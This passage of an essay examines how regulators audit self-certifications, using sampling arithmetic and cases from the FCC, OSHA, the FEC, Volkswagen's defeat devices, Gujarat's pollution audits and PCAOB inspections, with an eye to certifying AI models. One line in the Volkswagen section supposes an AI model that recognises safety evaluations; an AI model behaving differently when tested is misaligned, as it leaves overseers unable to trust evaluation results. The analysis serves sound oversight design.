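If 5% of certifications are false, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of certifications hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

By the same formula, a regulator that finds no false certifications in *n* audits can be 95% confident that the share of false certifications is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 5% after 59 clean audits and 1% after 300. Even 1% of the 19,582 certifications that GAO found the FCC had accepted would be nearly 200 false certifications.

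Imperfect audits weaken both results, because only a share *q* × *d* of audits find a false certification. With a sensitivity *d* of 0.5, the regulator needs 119 audits instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding a false certification when 5% are false, and 59 clean audits put the upper limit on the false share at about 10%. If the audits cannot detect a well-prepared lie, clean results are not evidence that such lies are rare, however many there are.

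Sampling companies makes little sense when only a handful certify. Suppose six companies each file one certification, and one of the six is false. A regulator that audits two companies has a one in three chance of picking the one that filed it, and if both audits are clean, the regulator has learned very little about the other four. It would do better to audit all six and sample the claims within each certification. A statement that a network covers a certain area rests on many smaller claims, such as that a transmitter of a given power stands at given coordinates. If there are 300 such claims and 5% of them are false, a random sample of 59 has slightly more than a 95% chance of including a false one. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so the same reasoning applies to their certifications.

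Sampling claims works poorly when a company has told only one lie. If one of the 300 claims is false, an auditor who checks 59 at random has about a 20% chance of finding it, and it may be the claim that matters most. The auditor should therefore check every claim that, if false, could by itself make the certification false in an important way, and sample the rest at random. The company should sign all its claims before it learns which ones the auditor has selected.

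### Random and targeted selection

Some licensing boards already select licensees for audit at random. The Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation's 1993 rule, *Random Audit of License Renewal Requirements*, required each professional board to begin a random audit within six months of the start of every licence period. Selected licensees had 21 days to produce their documents and could ask for up to 30 more. The rule set no minimum number of licensees to audit, so a board could comply with an audit rate too low to deter anyone.

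*Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* (Wood and Grose, 2019) defends random selection as fair, since everyone has a similar chance of being audited, and as a way to learn whether a policy works. But most random audits go to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 certifications are false, and the regulator can flag 1,000 suspicious ones, of which 200 are false. If an audit always detects a false certification, 200 random audits will find about 10, while 200 audits of flagged certifications will find about 40.

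But 300 of the 500 false certifications are unflagged. If the regulator audits only flagged certifications, it will never find these, and any licensee that learns to avoid a flag can lie safely. It also won't learn how common violations are overall, because the 20% rate applies only to flagged certifications. If it instead spends 150 audits on flagged certifications and 50 on a random sample of all certifications, it will find about 32 false ones, keep *p* above zero for everybody and get a rough estimate of the overall rate.

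The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a mixture of this kind to choose which workplaces to inspect from 1999 to 2014. For most of that period, it collected injury reports every year from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list, and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary one. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. OSHA thus sent inspectors to dangerous workplaces, and the listed workplaces that were not picked served as a comparison group.

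Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a smaller effect. Among the 13,251 workplaces it covered, those the lottery chose had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. This comparison understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and later visited 24% of the others. Correcting for this raises the estimate but requires more assumptions.

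Even the lower estimate suggests that the inspections were worthwhile. It implies 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of such an injury at about $53,500, so each inspection prevented about $43,000 worth of harm and cost OSHA about $3,400. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

The same three researchers had earlier found a similar effect in California, whose state agency inspected some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that inspections had reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers'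 injury logs, because an inspector who insists on better record-keeping can make injuries appear to rise. They did not know which workplaces had been in the agency's original draw, so they had to construct their own comparison group. For that reason, a review by the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate.

These studies measured how inspections affected safety at the inspected workplaces. They did not count false reports, and Levine noted that the California study left out any effect the threat of inspection may have had on other workplaces. The federal data are more useful for choosing targets. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Either method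 could have produced up to $850 million in social value over ten years.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that a bad record does not guarantee that a workplace is still dangerous. The researchers acknowledged that a company may object to an inspection based on a prediction nobody can explain. Their method also depended on OSHA's lottery, because they trained their models on workplaces that had been subject to random selection. A regulator that wants to predict which certifications are false also needs random audits. If it learns only from cases it already found suspicious, its model will tend to reproduce those suspicions.

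OSHA's lists had another weakness, which matters more for certifications. They relied on employers' own injury reports, so an employer could reduce its chance of an inspection by reporting fewer injuries. OSHA responded by auditing a random sample of the reports and imposing large fines for inaccurate ones. It also inspected some workplaces because they had reported very low injury rates or had not reported at all. Johnson and colleagues say that the random audits found little misreporting. But those audits compared the reports with the employers' own injury logs, so they could not reveal an injury that an employer had left out of both. This finding is therefore good evidence that employers copied their logs correctly, but weaker evidence that the logs were complete.

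### How the Federal Election Commission lost its random audits

Random audits can also fail politically. After the 1976 elections, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, set out to audit campaigns for the House of Representatives but could not afford to audit them all, so it had a computer select 10% of House seats at random. Wood and Grose report that 43% of the audits uncovered violations. The rules were new, so many campaigns may have broken them by mistake, but random audits are meant to reveal violation rates that high.

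The FEC told journalists that the audits were routine, but it did not publish the list of seats after the draw. It named the audited members of Congress only when the audits were complete, usually months later. Wood and Grose think that voters may have assumed the FEC suspected these members of wrongdoing, which would have been unfair to the 57% whose audits found no violations. At oversight hearings, some members complained about the audits and questioned whether the selection had been random. Congress then stopped funding the programme.

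Wood and Grose suggest that more openness might have helped the FEC. California's campaign finance regulator holds its draws in public and lists the results on its website, so anyone can see that politicians are selected by chance. But secrecy was only part of the FEC's problem. The people it audited also controlled its budget, and a public draw would not have changed that. A regulator that copies California should also hold the draw after the certifications are in, because otherwise everyone not selected would know before signing that they faced no random audit.

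## What an audit examines, from a second letter to a field test

An audit's sensitivity depends mostly on what the auditor asks for. At a minimum, the auditor can ask the licensee to repeat its statement. Supporting documents, such as a coverage map, give the auditor more to check. Original records, such as invoices, equipment logs and internal messages, are better still, because the licensee made them at the time and for its own purposes. The auditor can also rerun the test that the licensee relied on when it signed, or measure the condition directly at a time and place the licensee did not expect. Broadly, each kind of evidence is more expensive to gather than the one before, and the licensee has less control over it.

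### Asking again: the land mobile radio audit

The audit of land mobile radio licences that GAO mentioned used the cheapest method. Businesses and public safety bodies hold these licences for two-way radio. A licence ends automatically if the holder misses a buildout deadline or the station stops operating for a year, and the holder is supposed to tell the FCC. According to the FCC's *License Audits* (2004), the audit aimed to make the agency's licensing records more accurate.

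Between August 2001 and January 2002 the FCC sent more than 267,000 letters to ask licensees whether they had built their stations and were still operating them. The letters covered some 420,000 call signs, each identifying a licence. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Announces Final Phase of the Private Land Mobile Radio* (2004) gives a response rate of 73% for the first mailing, rising to 88% after a second in the spring of 2002. In February 2004, with about 14,000 call signs still unanswered, the FCC announced a third and final letter. If a licensee did not reply by the end of March, the FCC would presume that it had never built the station or had closed it, and would treat the licence as cancelled. The FCC's *Cancelled Call Sign Report* lists 37,448 cancelled call signs for this audit, about 9% of the total.

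Most of these cancellations probably came from licensees who replied. Urgent Communications' *FCC Part 90 deadline looms* (2004) reported 15,491 call signs with no reply that February, including about 2,300 whose letters the post office had returned. Even if the FCC cancelled all of those, nearly 22,000 cancellations remain. Presumably those licensees admitted that they had no working station or asked the FCC to cancel. They had little to lose by admitting it, since the licence was for a radio they did not use.

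This succeeded at the modest task of tidying a database. A later audit by letter recovered 32% of the 220 MHz licences it covered. But the 9% does not measure how many licensees had certified falsely, because it includes both firms that never built anything and firms that truthfully certified that they had built a station on time, then closed it after ten years of use.

The audit would also have missed most deliberate lies. A licensee that had falsely claimed to have built a station could simply repeat the claim. Someone who had been mistaken the first time would probably repeat the mistake. A careless signer might look more closely the second time, but the letter didn't require it. The audit probability *p* was 1 for every licence on the mailing list, but the sensitivity *d* was close to zero for any licensee willing to lie twice.

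Cancelling licences when nobody answered the letter also risked harming licensees who had done nothing wrong. The first letter went unanswered in 27% of cases, but a second mailing brought replies in more than half of those, raising the response rate by 15 percentage points. Allan Tilles, the communications lawyer who wrote the Urgent Communications article, warned that even licensees who had replied should check the FCC's website, because a firm hired to prepare the response might have filed it wrongly or not at all. Licensees had 30 days to appeal against a cancellation. After that, he expected reinstatement to be extremely difficult for anyone but a public safety agency, and even an agency could face a fine for operating without a licence in the meantime.

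The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Lists Private Land Mobile Licenses Cancelled* (2004) confirms that the audit included the public safety frequencies. A fire service whose clerk had mislaid three letters could therefore lose the licence for a working dispatch channel, and the FCC would offer the frequency to other applicants. The fire service might learn of this only when another user's transmissions interrupted its own. The size of this risk is unknown because the FCC's notices do not include the number of cancelled stations that were still on the air.

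### What documents and records can reveal

A reviewer can check the details in a supporting document against each other or against an earlier filing. The FCC's investigation of mobile coverage maps that carriers had filed for the Mobility Fund Phase II programme showed how far such checks can go.

The FCC planned to subsidise 4G service in areas where no carrier offered it without a subsidy. To find those areas, it required carriers to file maps by January 2018. Each map had to show where the carrier's computer model predicted a download speed of at least 5 megabits per second (Mbps), and a qualified engineer had to certify the map. Forty-eight carriers filed maps. After rural carriers and the state of Vermont disputed some of them, the FCC opened an investigation in December 2018. It published its findings a year later in the *Mobility Fund Phase II Coverage Maps Investigation Staff Report*.

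Staff began by comparing the new maps with the coverage maps that carriers already filed routinely, using their own assumptions. The new maps from AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile covered 18% to 19.5% less area than the old ones, as one might expect if the carriers had applied a stricter common standard. Verizon's map covered 1.4% more and U.S. Cellular's 0.5% more. This made staff wonder why those two had not refined their maps in the same way. The comparison was a sensible way to pick suspects, but T-Mobile would have passed it, and its map later did about as badly as Verizon's in the field. (T-Mobile was adding new frequencies at the time, which complicates the comparison.)

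The investigators also asked how each model treated the uplink, the signal from the phone back to the mast. A phone must keep acknowledging the data it receives, so it cannot download anything if its own signal is too weak to reach the mast. A map that ignores the uplink can show coverage where there is none. U.S. Cellular first told staff that its model had not taken the uplink into account. Under subpoena, it explained that it had calculated the uplink's range and left the uplink out because it reached farther than the downlink and so made no difference. Staff accepted this after seeing the calculations. Verizon confirmed that it had left the uplink out and argued that the rules required it to. Staff disagreed, but after reviewing Verizon's maps and link budgets they found no evidence that its projections were "clearly unreasonable". They could not establish that the missing uplink had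 made much difference to the map.

Like the FCC's review of buildout filings, this review could expose misunderstandings and contradictions, but it probably couldn't expose a false claim that was consistent, whether the person who prepared it was lying or trusted a bad model.

Original records are harder to fake. A licensee that decides to lie when its deadline arrives would have to forge months of invoices and maintenance logs, and some of these would have to agree with records held by suppliers and landlords. A careless signer often has no records to produce. Internal messages can also show what the signer knew, which helps a regulator distinguish a lie from a mistake. The subpoenas to Verizon and U.S. Cellular covered internal communications about their maps and details of any field measurements the carriers had made to confirm them. Staff noted that carriers monitor their networks closely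 and should already know about areas with no connection.

But records can be wrong from the start, as when an employer never logs an injury. An honest mistake can also affect every record a company keeps. If its engineers all use a model that underestimates the effect of hills and trees, its files will match its certification even though both are wrong.

### The drive tests

The FCC's field agents therefore measured coverage themselves. Between November 2018 and April 2019, they drove nearly 10,000 miles along six routes in 12 states with phones mounted in their vehicles. An app measured download speed about every 20 seconds. Staff kept only the tests from places where the carrier's map showed coverage, which left 24,649 tests.

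| Carrier | Drive tests | Reached 5 Mbps | Found no 4G signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 16,298 | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| T-Mobile | 6,095 | 63.2% | 21.3% |
| U.S. Cellular | 2,256 | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| All three | 24,649 | 62.3% | – |

According to the maps, a test at the edge of a mast's service area had an 80% chance of reaching 5 Mbps, which corresponds to 92% across the whole area. One failed test at the edge therefore proves very little. If the maps were right, three independent failures in the same place would happen only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But failures a few seconds apart are not independent, because the same congestion may cause all of them, so agents drove most routes more than once, at different times. No carrier reached 5 Mbps in even 80% of tests on any route. The best result was Verizon's 74.6% in Montana.

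Verizon objected that its map assumed a stationary phone outdoors, whereas a phone in a moving vehicle gets a weaker signal. That could explain part of the shortfall but probably not most of it, because stationary phones also did poorly. Agents ran 5,916 tests with stationary phones outside their vehicles at 42 locations, most of them chosen because they were near the edge of a carrier's coverage. Only 20 of the locations met the 80% standard, and at eight others no test reached 5 Mbps.

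This was a targeted audit. Staff chose the carriers and routes because of complaints and earlier test results, so the 62.3% does not estimate how accurate coverage maps were nationally. The other 45 carriers' maps may have been better or worse, and the large number of tests does not make up for the small number of routes. But the drive tests exposed a problem that a review of Verizon's technical files had not, and they would have done so whether the carriers had lied, been careless or trusted their models in good faith.

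The FCC nevertheless punished nobody. According to IEEE ComSoc's *FCC: Verizon, T-Mobile, and US Cellular exaggerated 4G-LTE coverage maps*, an official said the investigation had not established a clear violation of a specific rule. The carriers had used industry-standard models, and the tests had shown that those models did not match actual conditions. U.S. Cellular said it had warned the FCC that its instructions would produce overstated maps. The engineers had certified that the maps reflected coverage according to the required parameters. If a carrier had followed the instructions, its certification could be literally true even where a phone found no signal, and no audit can make up for a certification of the wrong thing.

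The tests did prevent the FCC from spending money based on the maps. According to Speed Matters' *FCC investigation finds Verizon and T-Mobile exaggerated coverage maps*, the FCC cancelled the planned $4.5 billion subsidy programme, announced a $9 billion 5G fund in its place, and chose to send carriers an advisory about the penalties for exaggeration. Staff also recommended that carriers submit samples of real speed tests with their maps. These samples would be more convincing if the FCC chose the locations, since carriers could otherwise test only near their masts.

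In March 2020 Congress required a new system of data collection, which the FCC's *Fourth Report and Order, Declaratory Ruling, and Fourth Further Notice* (2024) describes. Mobile carriers now use standard modelling parameters, both a corporate officer and an engineer must certify each filing, and the FCC can require a carrier to back up its claims about a particular area. By July 2024 staff had carried out thousands of these verifications across fixed and mobile services.

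### Volkswagen and the known test

Carriers could hardly have improved their networks along thousands of miles of road just for the few days when an agent might drive past, but a car is much easier to prepare for a test. American carmakers test their own models against emission limits, and the EPA repeats the laboratory test on some. ICCT (2015), a white paper from a transport research organisation, put the share at about 15% of vehicles. Repeating the test can expose invented results and honest measurement errors, but not a product that behaves differently when it is being tested.

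From the 2009 to the 2015 model years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. For a lie like this, *d* is zero however often the regulator repeats the test. Testing every model instead of 15% would only have produced more clean results. A similar problem would arise with an AI model that can recognise a safety evaluation.

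The evidence came from engineers at West Virginia University, whom the ICCT had hired to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary use. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on various routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one emitted roughly 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much.

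Three cars are too few to estimate how common cheating was across the industry. But the gap between laboratory and road results was too large to plausibly be chance, and software is the same in every car that carries it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that the road tests did not identify the cause but raised questions that led federal and Californian regulators to the software. Yacobucci (2015), writing for Congress's research service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing it in nearly half a million cars. One week after accusing the company, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to its confirmatory tests to look for such devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

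### Cleaner air on monitored days

If a regulator publishes the date of a test, companies can respond to it without special software. Many American air pollution monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. If the readings show that a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter rules and the county can lose federal highway money. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

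The study covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Satellite measurements showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, while the unmonitored days did not differ significantly from each other. Zou also checked for natural causes, though few would repeat every six days. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors of other pollutants that mostly used the same calendar but had no legal limit attached. When a six-day monitor was retired from the EPA's network, the gap around it disappeared.

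The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% when particle levels in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when they had been far below it. A county close to violating the limit could therefore appear cleaner than it was.

Zou could not observe who cut emissions, but found signs that local governments helped. They sometimes issue public warnings about bad air that urge people to drive less and use less energy. Across 6,232 such warnings, one was about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day, which implies that the monitoring schedule influenced around 100 of them. This evidence is only suggestive, and the warnings do not explain the whole gap.

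The counties did not sign certifications, but audits of certifications can have the same problem. The monitors were accurate and nobody had to falsify a reading, yet the readings were unrepresentative. An inspector who visited Straight Path's sites in the right week might likewise have seen working equipment.

Measuring every day solves that problem only if the instrument stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that they stopped recording at convenient times, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who relies on a licensee's own instruments should therefore investigate gaps in the data rather than fill them with an average.

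### The price of better evidence

Measuring on unpredictable days is often the cheapest way to improve an audit, because it takes no more equipment than measuring on known days. But a random schedule is harder to administer, which is partly why the EPA used a fixed calendar. The alternative is to measure so often that nobody can avoid it. Zou found no significant gap around monitors that ran every third day. EPA figures from 1993 put the annual cost of a monitor at about $21,000 if it ran every sixth day and $41,000 if it ran daily, so daily measurement at the roughly 600 six-day sites would have cost another $12 million a year. A surprise measurement may also catch a compliant licensee at a bad moment. At one location in New Mexico where Verizon's coverage met the standard, about one test in ten still failed. The regulator therefore has to pay for repeat measurements before it punishes anyone.

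Using original records takes up lawyers' time as well as engineers'. The FCC served its subpoenas in December 2018 and was still receiving files from Verizon in late March. Verizon also produced lists of the documents it was withholding as legally privileged. When the FCC published its findings, it blacked out technical details, so outsiders could not check all of its reasoning.

Independent measurement costs the most per case, though the amount can be modest. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report an award of about $69,387 for the West Virginia study, or some $23,000 per car, after they proposed a budget of $193,662. FCC field agents spent five months on drive tests that covered parts of three carriers' networks, and staff suggested asking Congress for money to do more. Who pays for a measurement also affects how much people can trust it.

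Expensive evidence leaves money for fewer audits, so a regulator has to weigh *d* against *p*. Suppose it has 1 million to spend on auditing 10,000 certifications. Checking a licensee's records costs 1,000 and exposes 80% of careless certifications but only 5% of well-prepared lies. A surprise field test costs 10,000 and exposes 90% of both. If the regulator spends everything on records, it can audit 1,000 licensees, which gives a careless signer an 8% chance of detection and a prepared liar a 0.5% chance. If it spends everything on field tests, it can audit only 100, and the chance is 0.9% for both. It could also check the records of 500 licensees and visit 50 of them at random. That would catch about 4% of careless signers and 0.7% of prepared liars, as long as nobody knew in advance who would be visited.

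## Who performs the audit, and who pays

A regulator that cannot afford enough audits can require companies to pay for their own. Each company hires a private auditor, who reports to the regulator, and the regulator keeps the power to punish violations. McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, recommends wider use of this arrangement because agencies have far too few inspectors. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of 9.1 million imported food shipments, or about 1.3%. Requiring every company to submit an audit raises the audit probability *p* to 1 in principle.

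However, the rule may lower the audit sensitivity *d*. A violation now reaches the regulator only if the auditor both finds and reports it, so *d* is the product of two probabilities. If an auditor finds 90% of violations and reports a third of those, *d* is only 30%. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has good reason to keep quiet, since the company can hire another auditor next year. A reputation for leniency also attracts other clients. An auditor that intends to report compliance regardless of the readings can skip taking them and charge less than an honest competitor. McAllister acknowledges that auditors who lacked independence from their clients contributed to the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s, and concludes that regulators must audit the auditors.

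### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose pollution control board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a private audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported the readings to the board.

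The scheme's rules included several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its review was mostly a formality.

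Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire private audit firms. They randomly assigned 233 of these plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
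- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the audited sites without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

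Rechecking 20% of audits threatens auditors much more than plants. A plant that persuades its auditor to falsify one audit has an 80% chance of escaping a recheck. An audit team that falsifies one audit at each of 15 plants has only about a 3.5% chance of escaping them all (0.8^15). Because each auditor files many reports, a regulator can learn a lot about auditors from a modest number of rechecks.

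Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants in the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

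The share of false readings fell by about 80%. Under the old system, rechecks put about 44% of readings above the limit, but auditors put only about 16% there, so their sensitivity was at most about 35%. It was much worse for dust (suspended particulate matter), where auditors reported violations at 7% of plants and rechecks found them at 59%. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, notes that auditors under the new system still placed too many readings just below the limit, so some were apparently still making up numbers.

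Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the new one. This is evidence that the new system did not work simply by attracting better auditors. It also suggests that incompetence was not the main cause of the old system's false readings, since a firm that could not measure pollution would get it wrong under both.

### From better reports to less pollution

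About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The drop came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the evidence for a cut in air pollution.

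The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the average reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1%, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but either way the effect on a typical plant was small.

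The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A very dirty plant therefore risked much more from a truthful report than a plant slightly over the limit did. Better auditing increases *d*, but it deters violations only if the regulator acts on them.

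A parallel trial found the same weakness in government inspections. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, recently retired board staff roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two to four a year. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. These preliminary estimates suggest that more inspections are not enough to reduce pollution when penalties rarely follow, but they do not prove that private audits work better than public inspections.

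The new system also had some gaps. In each of the two years, about 30% of its plants submitted no audit, some because they disputed that they had to, and the worst polluters may have been among them. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period the engineers doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors. They estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but called these figures tentative.

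### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought there were too few plants to test the changes separately and that some of the changes would fail alone. A higher fee without rechecks would give an auditor more money for the same invented readings. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

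The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling each season, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump in the old system. This is decent evidence that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. The evidence for rechecks is weaker. When engineers rechecked one of an auditor's clients in the old system, the auditor's reports on other plants in that system became more accurate, perhaps because it realised it might be caught there too.

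Italy has tested random assignment on its own. A 2011 reform took away mayors' power to choose the auditors of their municipal budgets and had auditors drawn at random instead. Each municipality switched when its auditor's term ended, which made it possible to compare towns before and after the change (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that random assignment led to larger budget surpluses and higher debt repayments, especially where mayors had been most likely to have captured their auditors. The study measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of audit reports, but the results suggest that letting the audited party choose its auditor is a large part of the problem.

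Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board can choose who audits whom. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, and bar them from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, provided that reasons are given in writing and a senior official approves. The government can use this power to correct a lenient auditor, but it can also overrule an honest one.

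### Inspecting the accountants

American public companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their financial statements. After Enron, Congress left that arrangement in place and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. It selects some of a firm's audits, reviews the work, and publishes a report.

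The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a signature resembles a careless certification. PCAOB (2026), an inspection report on Deloitte, states that most deficiencies do not necessarily mean the company's accounts contained a material error. The deficiency rate therefore measures how often auditors did too little work, unlike Gujarat's rate, which measures how often readings were false.

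By this measure, auditors often fall short. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a rate of 46% for all inspected firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports on separately, were even worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025. The "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) have done better. Their combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives a rate of 8% for the 2025 inspections.

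George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved that much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce such a drop about once in 14,000 times. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits this is speculation.

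The published rate can't show whether Kramer's suspicion is right, because it depends on both the share of audits that are deficient and the chance that an inspection finds and reports the deficiency. If 20% of Big Four audits were still deficient but the PCAOB now reported only 40% of those it used to, the rate would also be 8%. The Big Four's rate had been as low as 12% in 2020, and in the 2025 inspections the PCAOB still found deficiencies in about a third of audits by the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Both facts count somewhat against the suspicion, but neither rules out special treatment for the largest firms. Somebody would have to reinspect a sample of the same audits to find out, and the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential.

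### Inspecting building certifiers

In the Australian state of New South Wales, certifiers decide whether buildings meet the rules. Some work privately and others for local councils, but the law treats all of them as public officials when they certify. Private certifiers came under scrutiny after cracks appeared in a Sydney apartment tower and its residents had to leave. SBS's *NSW private building certifiers under scrutiny* reported that six private certifiers had approved 130 buildings with compliance problems. Judging how careless they were would require knowing how many buildings they had approved in total.

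The state usually targets its audits. NSW Government's *How we audit building certifiers* explains that officials look for certifiers who have complaints against them, past discipline or technically difficult projects, then email them to request records. Officials can seize records as evidence, and outcomes can range from advice to a fine or an entry in a public disciplinary register.

The state has also audited every certifier registered for houses. Sherrard (2025), a presentation by the state's Building Commissioner, reports that the audit covered 427 certifiers, 235 private and 192 employed by councils. Auditors examined the records of 728 projects, fewer than two per certifier. They found certifiers who relied on photographs and inspection reports that marked work as satisfactory while listing parts of it as unfinished. Many certifiers hardly knew the practice standard that their registration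 required them to follow. A separate audit of 38 apartment projects found faulty certification by both private and council certifiers, including fire safety deficiencies and use of the wrong version of the building code.

Sherrard gives no overall failure rate and does not compare the two groups, so the audits cannot show whether private certifiers do worse, only that a public salary doesn't guarantee a careful check. Both audits mostly examined paperwork, so they may have missed a lot. Sherrard estimated that 90% of new houses have the same fault in their damp-proofing, a layer that stops moisture rising through the walls. If that is roughly right, certifiers routinely approve houses with a defect that an inspector can see from outside.

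### Private auditors, public supervision

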